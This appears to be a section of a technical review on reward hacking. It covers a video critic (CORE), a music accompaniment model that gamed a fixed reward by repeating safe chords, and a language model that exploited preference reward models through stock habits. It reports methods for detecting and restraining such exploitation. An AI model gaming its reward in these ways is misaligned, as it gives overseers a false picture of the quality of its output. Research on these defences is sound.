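No program can check whether a video is good, so *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to rank good real videos above both generated clips and poor real videos. It includes the poor real videos so that the critic learns to judge quality, not just to spot fakes. The critic scores the video generator's half-finished clips and is updated ten times for each update to the generator.

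With a fixed critic, generated clips initially scored 0.12 points higher than real ones on a scale from 0 to 1. After 1,000 steps, the gap had doubled to 0.24, while the share of clips with clear motion had fallen from 68% to 28%. With CORE, the gap stayed near zero. But a small gap doesn't prove quality, because a critic too weak to tell the clips apart would also produce one. The updated critic separated them only weakly, scoring both at about 0.55.

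The "fixed" critic was only partly fixed, because it used features from inside the generator, which kept changing. The generator could therefore raise its score by altering those features as well as by altering the video. This may explain why exploitation was so fast.

The generator's loss in CORE has three parts:

- A relative target, which stops pushing once a generated clip scores as well as a real clip for the same prompt.
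- A kernel anchor, which pulls the generated clip's features towards those of that real clip. It resembles a feature-matching loss, although a prompt has no single correct video.
- The ordinary data loss on real videos.

Su and colleagues report results without the data loss only for the fixed critic. In that experiment, the reward reached about 0.95 within 20 updates, and the videos collapsed by step 100. The decline took hundreds of steps when the data loss was included, so the data loss delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it.

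They tested the other two parts with an updated critic, in short runs from the same partly trained generator:

| Generator's objective | Clips with clear motion | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 68.1% | 67.9 |
| Absolute target | 56.9% | 64.1 |
| Relative target | 69.4% | 65.9 |
| Relative target and kernel anchor | 84.7% | 61.5 |

The absolute target was a score of 0.9, which the generator never reached, so the critic pushed it toward higher scores at every step. In a longer run with this target and no kernel anchor, the share of clips with motion rose to 90% and then fell to 19%. Scores for consistency between frames improved as this share fell, because the videos had almost stopped moving.

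The critic in that run was also trained on real videos, so updating a critic on real data was not enough to keep training stable. The relative target fixed the loss of motion by limiting how strongly the generator could optimize for the score. The kernel anchor added more motion but lowered imaging quality, partly because the generator copied the movement and look of the training clips. CORE's imaging quality is higher in the main results, at 64.4, but still below the original generator's.

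None of these runs tests critic updates without any grounding, and the study doesn't show whether an updated critic still needs the data loss. It also used only automatic scores, with no human viewers.

### A discriminator added to a fixed reward

In image and audio codecs, a fidelity loss restrains a discriminator. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a discriminator as the restraint. The paper's model plays chords to accompany a live melody without knowing which notes come next. A fixed reward scores how well the chords fit the melody, and rules penalise faults such as long silences. When it was trained on these alone, the model exploited the reward by repeating a few safe chords.

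The discriminator compares the model's chord sequences with those in real songs. It doesn't receive the melody, so it evaluates only whether the chords are realistic. The model gets −ln(1 − *D*) as an extra reward, where *D* is the estimated probability that the chords are real.

To keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the model, the researchers updated it once for every five model updates during the first 200 steps. After that, they updated it only when the model was fooling it, meaning that the extra reward had averaged more than 1.0 (a *D* of about 0.63) over the last three steps. They updated the discriminator 67 times in 1,000 steps, including 27 times after the first 200.

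The table gives results for melodies from the test set. Harmony is the share of the time that the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity estimates the number of distinct chord patterns.

| Version | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Fixed reward and rules | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Fixed reward, rules and discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

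The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. Across three training runs, diversity rose by much more than the variation between runs, while harmony rose by about as much as that variation. The versions with and without the discriminator had the same KL penalty, so the penalty alone had not kept the chords varied.

Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems without knowing which was which. They gave the version with the discriminator the highest average ratings for harmony, speed of adaptation and their own sense of control. Its lead over ReaLchords, an earlier system trained on similar fixed rewards, was statistically significant for speed and control. One musician complained that ReaLchords "keeps giving me the same two chords". The automatic scores are better evidence of what the discriminator contributed, because ReaLchords also trained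 on less data and had no bonus for varied output, and the musicians did not try the new system without its discriminator.

The balance between the rewards still mattered, as doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony to 0.456. When Wu and colleagues removed the rules, the model produced invalid chord sequences that exploited the remaining rewards, even with the discriminator in place. Giving the discriminator the melody as well lowered both harmony and diversity, possibly because it memorised the training songs.

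*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) describes a similar approach for image generators, in which the reward model keeps learning to prefer reference images to generated ones. It reports that this largely prevents reward hacking but that the biases of existing scorers remain.

### Retraining once or penalising continuously

Retraining a reward model on known exploits can still fail. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model for clinical counselling and for creative writing, using reward models based on human preferences. As the reward rose, the model repeated certain words more often, until about 60% of its counselling replies began with "Okay" and almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic".

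The Dynalize method leaves the reward model fixed and adds penalties as exploits appear. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and may add to a list one new habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then checks every response for all the listed habits and subtracts 0.5 points for each one it finds. Dynalize drops a penalty when the sampled responses no longer trigger it.

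The table compares this with training on the reward model alone. Separate benchmarks, which also use language models as judges, measured quality.

| Task | Training signal | Best benchmark score | Score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Writing | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

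The penalties raised the peak and reduced, but did not eliminate, the later decline. For counselling, the same language model proposed the penalties and scored the benchmark, but the gains were similar with a second judge from another developer.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counselling reward model itself. They built about 15,000 pairs of responses, each containing two responses to the same prompt: a high-scoring one with none of the listed habits and another with at least one. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 training examples, retrained the reward model and started again. The benchmark score rose and then fell as before, but the model's exploits were mostly different.

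The reward model's accuracy on a test set of human preferences barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. Accuracy on such a test is a poor guide to how safe a critic is to train against. Cooper's reward model was 89% accurate before training, and the language model still exploited it when it was not updated.

The penalties most likely did better because of timing. The reward model was retrained once, which closed old exploits but left others open, and it was then a fixed critic again. Dynalize could respond to a new habit within a few steps. Replies beginning with "Okay" at first spread as they had without Dynalize, and became less common only after a penalty covered them.

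The two methods also differ in strength and in the information they draw on. A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every response that triggers it, while 15,000 extra pairs may change a reward model's scores only slightly. The language model that writes the penalties can recognise bad behaviour that the preference data never covered. Researchers could separate these explanations by retraining the reward model every few steps on the newest exploits, with the same language model labelling them.
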